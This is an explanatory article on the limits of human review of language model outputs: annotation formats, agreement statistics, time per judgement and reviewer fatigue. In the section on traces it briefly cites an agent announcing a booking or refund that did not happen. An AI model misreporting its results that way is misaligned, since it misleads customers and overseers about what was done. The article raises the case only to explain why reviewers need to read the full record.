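# The limits of human review of language model outputs

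## What does reviewing a model's outputs involve?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. The same prompt can produce a different reply each time, and many prompts, such as a request to summarize a report or answer an upset customer, have no single correct reply. So the people who build, test and buy these models read the replies, which are called outputs. A person who does this is a reviewer, also called an annotator, rater or judge. Reviewers usually work alone and record a label, score or preference for each output, which is called annotation.

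Programs can do part of this work, such as running a piece of generated code or checking a database to see whether an order exists, but they do badly on anything that takes judgement. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats human grading as the standard for calibrating other methods but lists it as slow and expensive. Reviewers' time is therefore scarce, and what they can accomplish with it depends first on why they are reading.

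### Three purposes

One purpose of review is to find out how a model fails. A failure mode is one specific way in which outputs go wrong, such as inventing a source or misreading a deadline, and nobody has a full list at the start. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure borrowed from qualitative research. The reviewer writes a free note on whatever looks wrong in each output, groups similar notes into categories, counts them, and keeps reading until new outputs stop revealing new failure modes, a point called saturation. *AI Evals*, a longer guide from the same teachers on hamel.dev, advises against writing a detailed rubric (a list of criteria) before this reading, because reviewers who are busy checking off criteria overlook problems that aren't on the list.

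Estimating how often a known failure occurs requires a fixed definition of the failure and a random sample of the relevant outputs. To find new kinds of failure, it is better to look where problems are likely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, suggests reading runs that hit errors or ended suspiciously early, and oversampling rare but important kinds of conversation. It also warns that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. A reviewer who finds 40 failures in 100 conversations that customers complained about has learned a good deal about how the model fails. But the reviewer can't tell whether it fails in 40% of all conversations or in 2% without knowing how those conversations relate to the rest and weighting the count accordingly. The final counts in Husain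 and Shankar's procedure also partly reflect how the cases were found, because after a first batch they let an AI agent search for more cases of the failures already described.

The remaining purpose of review is to decide which of two models is better. The reviewer compares their answers to the same prompts, and does not need to know either model's failure rate or identify every fault. This comparison does not establish whether the better model is good enough to use.

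### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's automated assistant: "My parcel was due on 3 March and came on 8 March. You refund postage if a parcel is more than five days late. Do I get my postage back?" One model produces answer A: "No. Your parcel was five days late, and refunds start at six." Another produces answer B: "I'm so sorry about the wait! Your parcel came five days late, so yes, you qualify. Reply with your order number and we'll start the refund."

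Answer A is correct but curt. Answer B is warm and offers a next step, but it is wrong by one day, an error a hurried reader could easily miss.

A reviewer scoring overall quality from 1 to 5 might give A a 3 and B a 2. A second reviewer, who thinks a mistake about money is unacceptable, might give B a 1, even though both reviewers saw the same mistake. hamel.dev recommends plain pass or fail because neighbouring points on a scale mean different things to different people, and unsure reviewers drift to the middle. But pass or fail loses information. Anthropic argues for partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and then fails to issue the refund is still better than one that fails at once. Splitting the judgement into several yes-or-no questions avoids some of these problems. Reviewers could be asked whether the answer is right about eligibility and whether it tells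 the customer what to do next. A gets a yes and a no, B gets a no and a yes, and the shop can decide how much each question matters.

In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer only picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. A reviewer who notices an error in one answer will probably pick the other. Any result other than a tie is a decisive judgement, and recording it takes one keystroke. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or show whether the chosen answer was also poor.

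A reviewer might write a free-text note such as "Treats 'more than five' as 'five or more', but the tone is friendly." Such notes take longer to write than a score and can't be averaged, but an engineer can use them to see what to fix. If similar notes accumulate about minimum orders and age limits, the reviewer has found a failure mode, which could be labeled "gets thresholds wrong".

Suppose three reviewers judge the pair separately, and two choose A while one chooses B. When they talk, they may find that the third missed the words "more than", and the discussion corrects the mistake. Or the third may have seen the words but believe that a decent shop would pay anyway, in which case the reviewers disagree about the standard and need a rule. hamel.dev recommends having people label independently first, then ask which part of the rubric caused the split, write a rule or example that covers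 it, and relabel the affected outputs. A domain expert decides any remaining disputes. Settling disagreements by discussion or by a further reviewer is called adjudication. In this example, the group might agree on a written rule that an answer fails if it is wrong about eligibility, however kind it is.

These forms take different amounts of work, even on the same material. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues evaluated the same eight generated texts using six of them: direct ratings, pairwise comparisons, yes-or-no agreement with a criterion, best-worst scaling (the reader sees four texts and marks the best and the worst), written comments and interviews. Eight texts make eight items to rate, but 28 pairs if each text is compared with every other.

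### What the reviewer sees

The parcel answers are single messages, but many systems now work as agents, in which the model takes a series of steps and uses software tools before it replies. The shop's assistant might look up the order, open the refund policy and send a request to the payment system before writing to the customer. The full record of these steps and tool calls is called a trace, transcript or log. Reviewers need it because the final message can be false in ways they can't detect from the message alone. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, although success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the shop's assistant might promise a refund when the trace contains an error from the payment system.

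Traces can be very long. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more ground. Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in a trace, since one early mistake often causes several later ones. These are sensible ways to save time, but the reviewer does not judge everything in the record.

A blind comparison hides which model wrote which output, because a reviewer who knows that an answer came from the expensive new model may read it more generously or more harshly. A careful design also shuffles the order of the answers, because position can sway a choice. Dubois and colleagues similarly say that people checking an automated grader should know neither the grader's verdicts nor the result the researcher expects. Blinding can still fail, since a reviewer who has used one of the models for months may recognise its phrasing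 or layout.

Programs can also review outputs. An automated metric is a score that a program computes without a person reading the output. When that program is a language model, it is called an LLM judge. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives one or more outputs, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a score, ranking or label, possibly with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Given the parcel question, both answers and an instruction to prefer factual correctness, it might return "A" and a sentence about the five-day rule. To find out how often such verdicts are right, developers have to check them against human judgements, so using an LLM judge still requires some human reading.

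### Agreement is not accuracy

When two people review the same outputs, an obvious way to check their work is to measure how often they agree. The raw percentage makes them look more reliable than they are, because even two people labelling at random would agree some of the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this.

Suppose two reviewers each mark the same 100 outputs pass or fail.

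| | Second reviewer: fail | Second reviewer: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: fail | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First reviewer: pass | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 15 fails and 65 passes, so observed agreement is 0.80. For chance agreement, imagine that each reviewer keeps the same overall rate of fails but hands them out blindly. Both would then say "fail" on 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of the outputs and "pass" on 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, which makes 0.62 in all. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula for two reviewers, known as Cohen's kappa:

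κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreements. The reviewers here disagreed on 20 outputs, and chance alone would have produced 38 disagreements. They therefore had about 53% of the disagreement expected by chance, and kappa is the remaining 47%.

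Correcting for chance agreement matters most when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each fail five outputs out of 100, with only one in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. Nearly all of their agreement is on passing outputs that almost anyone would pass. The shop wants to know about the failures, and the reviewers agree on only one of the nine outputs that at least one of them failed.

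Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Suppose whoever wrote the shop's guidelines for reviewers carelessly wrote that refunds start at five days. Two diligent reviewers will both pass answer B and every answer like it. They could reach a kappa of 1 while being wrong about every parcel that came exactly five days late. James points out more generally that agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias. Agreement is evidence that the labelling is consistent (reliability), but showing that the labels capture what they are supposed to capture (validity) requires other evidence, such as a comparison with facts established some other way.

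Reviewers who often disagree can still produce useful labels. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for high-quality labels. To see why high agreement might not be necessary, suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time on pass-or-fail questions, make errors independently, and see as many good outputs as bad ones. Any two of them would agree on only 68% of outputs, a kappa of 0.36, but the majority of the three would be right about 90% of the time. This result depends on the errors being independent, so it would not hold if the reviewers shared a misreading of the guidelines.

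### Two separate limits

Human review can fall short because the reviewer misjudges an output. The reviewer may skim past a phrase like "more than", lack the knowledge to spot an error, or be tired. Reading more outputs in the same way does not fix this. If a model is wrong about eligibility in 10% of its answers and the reviewer catches only half of those errors, reviewing ten thousand answers will give a precise estimate of the error rate, but it will be very close to 5%, half the true rate.

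The other limit is the number of comparisons, which matters even if every judgement is perfect. Suppose two models are equally good, and a flawless reviewer compares them on ten prompts with no ties. About one time in three, one of the models will win at least seven of the ten by luck. Since the reviewer already makes no mistakes, only comparing more pairs can reduce the effect of luck. Small samples also make measures of agreement imprecise. In a hypothetical case from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings and reach a kappa of 0.69, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.

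Even when a reviewer's mistakes are careless slips rather than consistent bias, a larger sample often doesn't correct the error they cause in the measured failure rate. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are bad, and a reviewer mislabels one in ten of the good outputs and one in ten of the bad ones. The reviewer flags nine bad outputs and nine good ones, and reports a failure rate of 18% rather than the true 10%.

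Careless mistakes pull the result of a two-model comparison towards an even split. If careful judges would prefer one model in 60% of decisive judgements, the preference margin (the distance from one half, written δ) is 0.10. A reviewer who guesses on half of the pairs will prefer that model in only 55%, which reduces the margin to 0.05. Smaller margins take more judgements to detect, so the shop has to ask a reviewer who is already guessing to read more.

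## How long does it take to judge one output?

Recent studies report times from under nine seconds for putting one label on a tweet to more than an hour for comparing pieces of professional work. A time per output therefore means little unless we know what the reviewer had to do.

A single judgement on something short takes the least time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students sort 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, into five categories such as positive and neutral. People wrote these tweets, but sorting them is much like passing or failing a model's one-line reply. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) asked for one score from 1 to 5 for how well a computer-generated spoken dialogue followed its storyline.

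Other studies asked more of their reviewers. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) showed reviewers a very short story, had them write their own advice to its author, and then asked up to seven multiple-choice questions about a model's advice. The seven students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) read two stories side by side and chose between them six times, once overall and once for each of five qualities such as empathy. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), volunteers scored models' answers against a reference answer written by experts. In *BanglaMemeX* (Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled human-made memes in Bangla for humour, sarcasm and other qualities, then explained the memes in writing.

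| Task | Study | Time for one item | Items in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label on a tweet | Abdulmumin and colleagues | median about 20 seconds in training, under 9 by the sixth batch | 1,080 to 2,400 |
| One score for a spoken dialogue | Züfle and colleagues | 56 seconds (60 in 56.1 minutes) | 385 |
| Own advice, then questions on a model's advice | Rashkin and colleagues | median 82.3 seconds | 262 |
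| Six choices between two stories | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | median 5.2 minutes; individual medians from 108 to 418 seconds | 69 (from 52 to 200) |
| One score against a reference answer | Aledhari and colleagues | about 5.8 minutes (620 in about 60 hours) | 62 |
| Labels and a written explanation for a meme | Sakib and colleagues | about 10 minutes | 36 |

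The last column divides six hours by the time per item, without allowing for breaks. Software timed the tweets and the story pairs, but the volunteers scoring answers estimated their own hours, so small differences between rows mean little. The times also leave out preparation and redoing work. Rashkin and colleagues put their reviewers through a tutorial and a qualifying quiz, checked their work after every batch, and still had other people redo about 360 of some 5,760 responses.

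### Reading speed sets a minimum

Judging a whole text takes at least as long as reading it. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At the non-fiction speed, an average reader needs about 2.1 minutes to read a 500-word answer and 4.2 minutes to read two. The customer's question about the late parcel and the two models' replies total 68 words, which take about 17 seconds to read.

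*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gives the stories' lengths, so we can check the time for the story comparison against reading speed. A pair averaged about 1,070 words, which takes 4.1 minutes to read at the fiction speed. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes, leaving a little over a minute for six choices, which seems about right.

The fastest reader's median of 108 seconds per pair is harder to explain, because it means reading nearly 600 words a minute even if the six choices took no time. The study kept this reader's answers because the student was also a professional reader, worked at a steady pace, and had no more influence on the overall result than slower readers did. But the check on influence doesn't show whether this reader skimmed. Any two readers agreed on only about 54% of choices, when coin flips would give 50%, so dropping someone who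 had barely looked at the stories would hardly have changed the result either. Readers also had no financial reason to slow down, since each received $100 for the whole job, which took the fastest about two hours and the slowest about seven.

The same calculation can show that a reported workload is impossible. Suppose a contractor says that one person reviewed 1,000 answers of 500 words each in a day. Reading them would take 35 hours at the average speed, and more than 17 at twice that speed. The reviewer must have judged many of the answers on only part of the text. This is sometimes reasonable, since an error in the opening line may be enough to fail an answer, but a reviewer can't vouch for an answer without reading all of it. The minimum is approximate, because people read code and tables differently from prose and many reviewers work in a second language.

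### What reviewers do besides reading

Extra criteria add proportionally little time when the text is long. In the story comparison, the time left after reading averages about 11 seconds per choice. At that rate, a seventh question would add under 4% to the time for each pair, but it would lengthen a 20-second task by about half.

Most of the stories in Rashkin and colleagues' task were only a few sentences long and the models' advice averaged roughly 50 words, so reading probably took less than half of the 82 seconds. Reviewers spent the rest answering the questions and giving their own advice, which averaged only about ten words.

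Written reasons can take far longer to produce than their length suggests. Sakib and colleagues' annotators spent ten minutes on each meme, twice as long as the student readers spent on a pair of 500-word stories. The annotators typed out the caption, chose labels in five categories, marked the part of the picture that carried a metaphor, described the metaphors and wrote an explanation of the whole, averaging about 100 characters. Most of the time presumably went on working out what the meme meant, and a reviewer who has to say why an agent failed faces a similar job. Making reasons optional saves this time, but many judgments then come without one. The story readers, whose comments were optional, left 112 comments on 420 readings, or about one for every four.

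The ten-minute figure is rough. Sakib and colleagues set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day, because annotators had reported that their attention slipped beyond that, and enforced a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of work. At ten minutes per meme, an annotator could judge only 27 to 35 memes in a session of six to seven hours with those breaks. Either the average meme took less than ten minutes or the annotators seldom came near the limit.

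None of these tasks required reviewers to check whether a factual claim was true, which can take longer than everything else combined. Aledhari and colleagues spared their reviewers this work by preparing reference answers in advance. An expert drafted each one, at least two others reviewed it, and they revised it until all agreed. That is a lot of work for one answer, but the researchers then used the 62 reference answers for more than 29,000 judgements. The method doesn't help much with ordinary users' questions, which may come up only once. If the customer with the late parcel had not quoted the refund rule, the reviewer would have had to look for it in the shop's terms, which could easily have taken longer than reading both replies.

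Practice, however, shortens the time. The students labelling tweets more than halved their time per tweet between training and the sixth batch, though the speedup alone doesn't show that their labelling improved.

### Forty-seven people, sixty hours each

Aledhari and colleagues asked each of their 47 volunteers to read an unusual amount. Each volunteer put the same 62 questions to ten models through the models' public websites, saved the 620 responses without the models' names, and scored each response from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference answer) to 5 (completely faithful). Because each volunteer collected a fresh set of responses, the 29,140 scores cover up to 29,140 different texts, each scored by one person.

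Responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 3, and those from the other eight models averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. The paper calls the distance from a perfect score "response drift". It measures distance from one particular answer, as the paper acknowledges, so a correct response that took a different approach could score badly.

The volunteers reported spending about 60 hours each, or 5.8 minutes per response. That is plausible given typical reading speeds. The reference answers ran from 150 to 400 words, and if the responses were about as long, reading both would take between 1.3 and 3.4 minutes. It is unclear whether the 60 hours include collecting the responses. If they do, and collecting each one took a minute, judging it took 4.8 minutes. The paper is inconsistent about how long the work lasted. It describes the work as taking two to four weeks, but gives a median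 of 30 days and a range of 15 to 60.

The instructions allowed at most 60 responses per session, with breaks between sessions. Sixty responses at 5.8 minutes each would take nearly six hours, but the volunteers reported working one to four hours a day, which is enough for about 41 responses at most. The limit therefore probably made little difference, and the sessions were short because of how much time unpaid people would give in a day. The researchers also varied the order of the responses from person to person. This spreads any tiredness evenly over the models, so it shouldn't favour one of them, but it does not make a tired reviewer more accurate.

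### What one person can read in a year

Suppose a reviewer judges one output a minute, six hours a day, 220 days a year. The reviewer would judge 60 × 6 × 220 = 79,200 outputs a year, and would need more than twelve and a half years to judge a million.

Even this is optimistic. Züfle and colleagues' reviewers judged about one dialogue a minute, but only in a session of about an hour. Six hours of judging a day is more than the meme annotators did, excluding breaks. An average reader can read only 238 words in a minute, which leaves no time to think about them. At Aledhari and colleagues' pace, the yearly total falls to about 13,600 outputs, and a million would take 73 years. If three people judge every output, as in Rashkin and colleagues' study, the total reviewing time triples.

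Few projects need a million human judgements, but teams can use the same rates to plan smaller ones. At one minute each, a thousand outputs take about 17 hours, or three working days. At 5.8 minutes each, they take 97 hours, or a little over three weeks. A team that budgets one minute per output but needs 5.8 will run out of reviewers' time with less than a fifth of the outputs judged.

Researchers already limit human review at much smaller scales. Züfle and colleagues scored ten versions of their dialogue model with an LLM judge, but asked people to rate only two of them alongside the original dialogues. They cite the 56-minute sessions as evidence that such evaluations need automated metrics. The sessions took 12 people about 11 hours in total, which is manageable once but would be prohibitive if repeated after every change to a model.

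### Long traces and professional work

An agent's trace can be far longer than anything in the table. Reading a 20,000-word trace once at 238 words a minute would take 84 minutes, so a reviewer could finish four in a six-hour day and fewer than 950 in a year. This estimate uses reading speed alone and could be off in either direction, because reviewers can skip repetitive log entries but have to slow down for code.

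Shortcuts vary in how much time they save. Reading only the first and last 1,000 words would cut the 84 minutes to about eight, but the reviewer would miss a failed refund request in the middle. Husain and Shankar's advice to note only the first failure saves little time when most traces have no failures, even if the reviewer stops reading at that point. Suppose one trace in ten contains a failure, and the first failure appears halfway through on average. The reviewer still has to read the other nine traces to the end to know that they are clean, which means reading 95% of the words.

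Judging professional work takes time because reviewers must check it as well as read it. *GDPval*, a 2025 OpenAI study, had experts from 44 occupations set tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts in the same occupations then compared unlabelled results from models and people, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The tasks took a professional about seven hours, so judging the results took at least a seventh as long as doing the work.

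A single comparison on each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI released would take more than 220 hours, or about 37 six-hour days. One person could not do them all, because each task needs a reviewer who knows the occupation it comes from, such as nursing or accounting.

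## How does judgement change over a long session?

A schedule that sets a fixed review rate for the whole day assumes that the reviewer judges the last output as well as the first. After five hours, a reviewer may know the rules better or may have stopped looking carefully. Either would speed up the work, and it is seldom possible to tell which has happened from the labels alone, because there is usually no independent record of the right answers. Most of the evidence is therefore about how labels change over time, with much less about whether they get worse.

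### Search ratings at Bing

The largest study, *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), analysed several hundred thousand ratings of search results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For each rating, a worker saw a query and a web page, and graded the page on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The workers had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test. Auditors kept checking their scores, and Microsoft paid the workers by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

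The researchers counted a run of ratings as one session if it had no gap longer than an hour. Within a session, scores rose by 1.09 points an hour. The scale's five steps are 25 points apart, so this is equivalent to one rating in 23 moving up a step for every hour worked. The difference between consecutive scores also shrank by 0.016 points per rating, and each rating took 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Workers saw pages in random order, so the rise in scores is unlikely to be due to better pages appearing late in the session.

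Thomas and colleagues attribute these changes to fatigue. A careful rating involves checking several things, such as the writer's expertise and whether the page suits the user's region, and a tired worker may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate. This is plausible, but the analysis had no correct scores to compare with, so it can't show that the later ratings were less accurate. The layout of the buttons may also have made good scores easier to click. The upward drift was strongest around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but at night scores fell as people kept working, a reversal that fatigue alone doesn't easily explain.

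Average scores also varied with the time of day itself, from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. The day of the week shifted scores by about a point in either direction, and the pattern differed by country. Workers in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and those in Spain gave lower scores on Mondays. These shifts remained after the researchers accounted for differences between individual workers.

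Even effects of this size can distort a comparison between two versions of a search engine, which usually differ by at most a few points on the same scale. Suppose a worker spends the first two hours of a session rating the old version's results and the next two rating the new version's. The worker rates the new results two hours later on average, so the drift alone gives them an advantage of about 2.2 points. This can happen by accident, because a team often has ratings for its existing system before it builds the new one.

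One such false signal appeared at Bing in April 2021. A score that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the fall, and a fresh set of ratings brought the score back to normal. The fall coincided with the start of a major religious festival, and most of the biggest changes were in countries where many people observe it. The researchers suspect that some raters were tired or hungry, but they can't prove it.

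Scores differed more between workers than they drifted within sessions. After adjusting for that drift, workers' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, and the middle half of workers fell within a 13-point range. Giving one model's outputs to one reviewer and a second model's to another could therefore distort a comparison far more than drift within a session.

### The first label

An early judgement in a session can become a reference point for later ones, an effect called anchoring. When a Bing worker's first rating was "perfect", later ratings in the session were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". After a first rating of "bad", they were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". These are relative changes, so a 47% increase would raise a rating's share from 10% of pages to about 15%.

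Some of this may reflect generous workers, who would give high ratings throughout. But a fixed habit would not explain why part of the effect faded. The second rating was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely to, and soon after the tenth, ratings matched the first no more often than expected by chance.

Early examples can also push scores the other way. In an experiment by Falk Scholer and colleagues, which Thomas and colleagues describe, people first judged twenty documents of high, medium or low quality. Those who started with good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than those who started with bad ones. These people judged documents on one topic, whereas the Bing workers saw a mixture. Because it is hard to predict which effect a new task will produce, starting with practice outputs and leaving them out of the results is safer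 than correcting the scores afterwards.

### Falling agreement over ten weeks

Judgement can change over weeks as well as hours. The three students who sorted tweets in Setswana worked from mid-March to late May, and Abdulmumin and colleagues tracked how often they agreed. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. The version of kappa they used assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories. With five categories, two students therefore gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% by the end. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as excellent by the usual convention but does not show the decline.

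The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot". However, runs also get longer when one or two categories become more common. If tweets came in random order with the overall mix of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, an attentive student would produce runs averaging 1.6 labels. With 5% positive, 45% negative and 50% neutral, the average would be 1.8. A modest change in the mix of tweets could therefore explain most of the growth.

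Speed does not explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as much time on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

Agreement had a much stronger link with how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
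|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The paper suggests that students who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar understanding of borderline cases. But a gradual change in standards doesn't fit the pattern well. Kappa drops by 0.18 once the gap between their labels exceeds a minute, and is then the same for gaps of half an hour and half a day.

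A simpler explanation is that the students sometimes sat together and talked. They were supposed to work independently, and the software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. Three people working separately would soon be labelling different tweets, even if they started together. If one takes ten seconds per tweet and another takes twelve, they are a minute apart after 30 tweets. Yet the students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another and only 120 with a gap of between a minute and an hour.

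Their agreement on those 901 tweets was also suspiciously high. A kappa of 0.98 means that two students disagreed on fewer than 2% of the tweets, even though the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. In another study by Scholer and colleagues, people who unknowingly judged a near-identical copy of a document changed their label 15 to 24% of the time. The task was different, but it would be surprising if three people agreed with one another so much more often than individuals agreed with their own earlier labels.

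If the students did confer, agreement may have fallen mainly because they stopped conferring. The average gap between labels was under a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Suppose tweets labelled together have a kappa of 0.98 and the rest have 0.65. A first batch with 82% of its tweets labelled together would then have the observed kappa of 0.92, even if the students were no more careful in March than in May.

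The university calendar is another possible explanation. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students may have spread the work over more days, paid less attention to it, or both. The tweets could also have become harder, although agreement had little connection with their length or how clearly they were in Setswana. Because all these things changed together, the study can't separate fatigue from scheduling.

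The paper recommends having everyone label the same tweets at the same time in shared online sessions. If the high agreement came from talking, these sessions would produce consistent labels without three independent opinions. The paper also recommends finishing each batch within about 48 hours, reporting kappa for every batch, and repeating a few training items at the start of each one, none of which carries that risk.

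### Leniency and discrimination

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators became less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through the task, though the effect was small. The Bing workers also found less fault with pages as a daytime session went on. Whether this drift matters depends on how the labels are used.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose the score a reviewer gives at time *t* is

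score = a(t) + b(t) × quality + random error

Here *a* is the reviewer's leniency, which raises or lowers every score equally, and *b* is discrimination, meaning how strongly the score responds to real differences in quality. If the reviewer scores answers A and B together, the difference between the scores is

b(t) × (quality of A − quality of B) + random error

When a reviewer compares two answers side by side, growing leniency tends not to change which one wins. A reviewer who has become half a point more generous gives both answers the extra half point, so the better one still tends to come out ahead. When the reviewer scores answers separately, one answer in a pair may get a more lenient score than the other. But if the answers come in random order, each model gets about as many late scores as early ones, so the drift roughly cancels over many answers.

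Shuffling does not protect estimates of how often a model fails. Suppose a reviewer fails 10% of a shop assistant's answers in the morning and, having grown more lenient, only 8% of equally good answers in the afternoon. The reported failure rate will be 9% whatever order the answers come in. If the morning standard was right, that rate is one percentage point too low.

Random order treats both models fairly, but it can't restore a reviewer's lost ability to tell their outputs apart. Guessing on half of the pairs halves the preference margin. If a reviewer starts with no guesses and guesses steadily more often, reaching half of the pairs by the end, the margin over the whole session shrinks by about a quarter, which makes the difference between the models harder to see.

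Even leniency stops cancelling out near the top of a scale, because a reviewer who gives 5 out of 5 to every decent answer can't score a better one higher. This also makes the Bing results hard to interpret, since consecutive scores would become more alike if workers were distinguishing less between answers, but also if their scores were bunching near the top. A tired reviewer may also choose the longer answer rather than guess at random, which would favour the wordier model however well the team has shuffled the pairs.

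### A million mammograms

To measure leniency and discrimination separately, researchers need to know the right answers. Breast screening comes close to providing these, because many of the cancers that specialists miss cause symptoms later. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 specialists in England who read X-ray images from more than a million women and decided whether to call each woman back for further tests. The researchers counted cancers found at screening and those that appeared within the next three years.

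Between the start of a session and the 200th woman without a break of at least 20 minutes, the share of women called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the specialists' average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The specialists raised fewer false alarms, with no statistically significant fall in the cancers they detected, so their overall accuracy improved. From classic experiments, one would have expected the opposite, because radar operators and people doing similar watching tasks began missing signals after about half an hour.

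In one part of the trial, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on. This helps to rule out differences between the women as the cause of the decline. The same decline appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because specialists who worked long sessions were stricter about callbacks from the start.

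Because cancers were rare, the evidence that detection held steady is less precise than the study's size suggests. The study estimates how the odds of detecting a cancer changed with every five women read. Compounded over 200 women, the best estimate is that the odds fell by about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Detection could therefore have fallen moderately, although callbacks clearly fell more.

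Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the result to a change in threshold. Early in a session, specialists called back women with very faint signs, few of whom had cancer. Later they needed stronger signs, which avoided many false alarms but missed few additional cancers. Their ability to tell women with cancer from those without it stayed about the same. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar change. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19%, but detected cancers fell by 5%. The Norwegian specialists may have started with a threshold where becoming stricter meant missing more cancers, though the two programmes also screened different populations.

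Breaks partly reversed the change. Specialists called back about 5% of women when they started a session after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% when the researchers also counted sessions that followed shorter breaks. The rate then fell again as they worked. A break therefore rests reviewers but also changes the standard they apply, and here it brought back some false alarms.

This is a reason to hesitate before assuming that long sessions or faster work must harm accuracy. But screening specialists differ from most people who review language models. They read images from at least 5,000 women a year, chose their own breaks, and could often form a useful impression of an image at a glance. A wrong answer about a refund deadline may look correct until the reviewer reads the words "more than". A reviewer who becomes less willing to flag such answers may miss more real errors and gain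 little from raising fewer false alarms. The study does not show how many hours that reviewer can work well.

### Evidence from language model outputs

No published experiment appears to have assigned people to sessions of different lengths and measured how well they judged language model outputs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the closest experiment in screening research, which involved 22 airport baggage screeners. One group worked for 20 minutes, while the other worked for up to 60 and could take breaks. Both caught about the same share of simulated threats, but performance declined over time when bags came through quickly.

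In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 participants each compare 20 pairs of language model responses, either by reading them or by hearing a synthetic voice read them aloud, and score every response from 1 to 100. The participants got faster as they went on, especially those who were reading, but their average scores didn't change detectably. The researchers conclude that people were becoming more efficient rather than less careful.

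That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Stable averages mean that people probably didn't become much more lenient, but they could have become careless without changing their average scores. The sessions were also short. Readers took 79 seconds per pair, or about 26 minutes for all 20. At Bing's rate, scores would rise by only half a point in that time, well within the study's margin of error.

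People normally speed up even before they have had time to get tired. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts a moderator should check first. They took an average of 31.7 seconds over the first pair, 21.1 over the second and 13.2 over the fifteenth. Most of the early change must have come from learning the task. A steady pace is also weak evidence of steady attention. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* checked for fatigue by tracking the time its readers spent on each pair of stories, but this could miss readers who skimmed at a constant speed.

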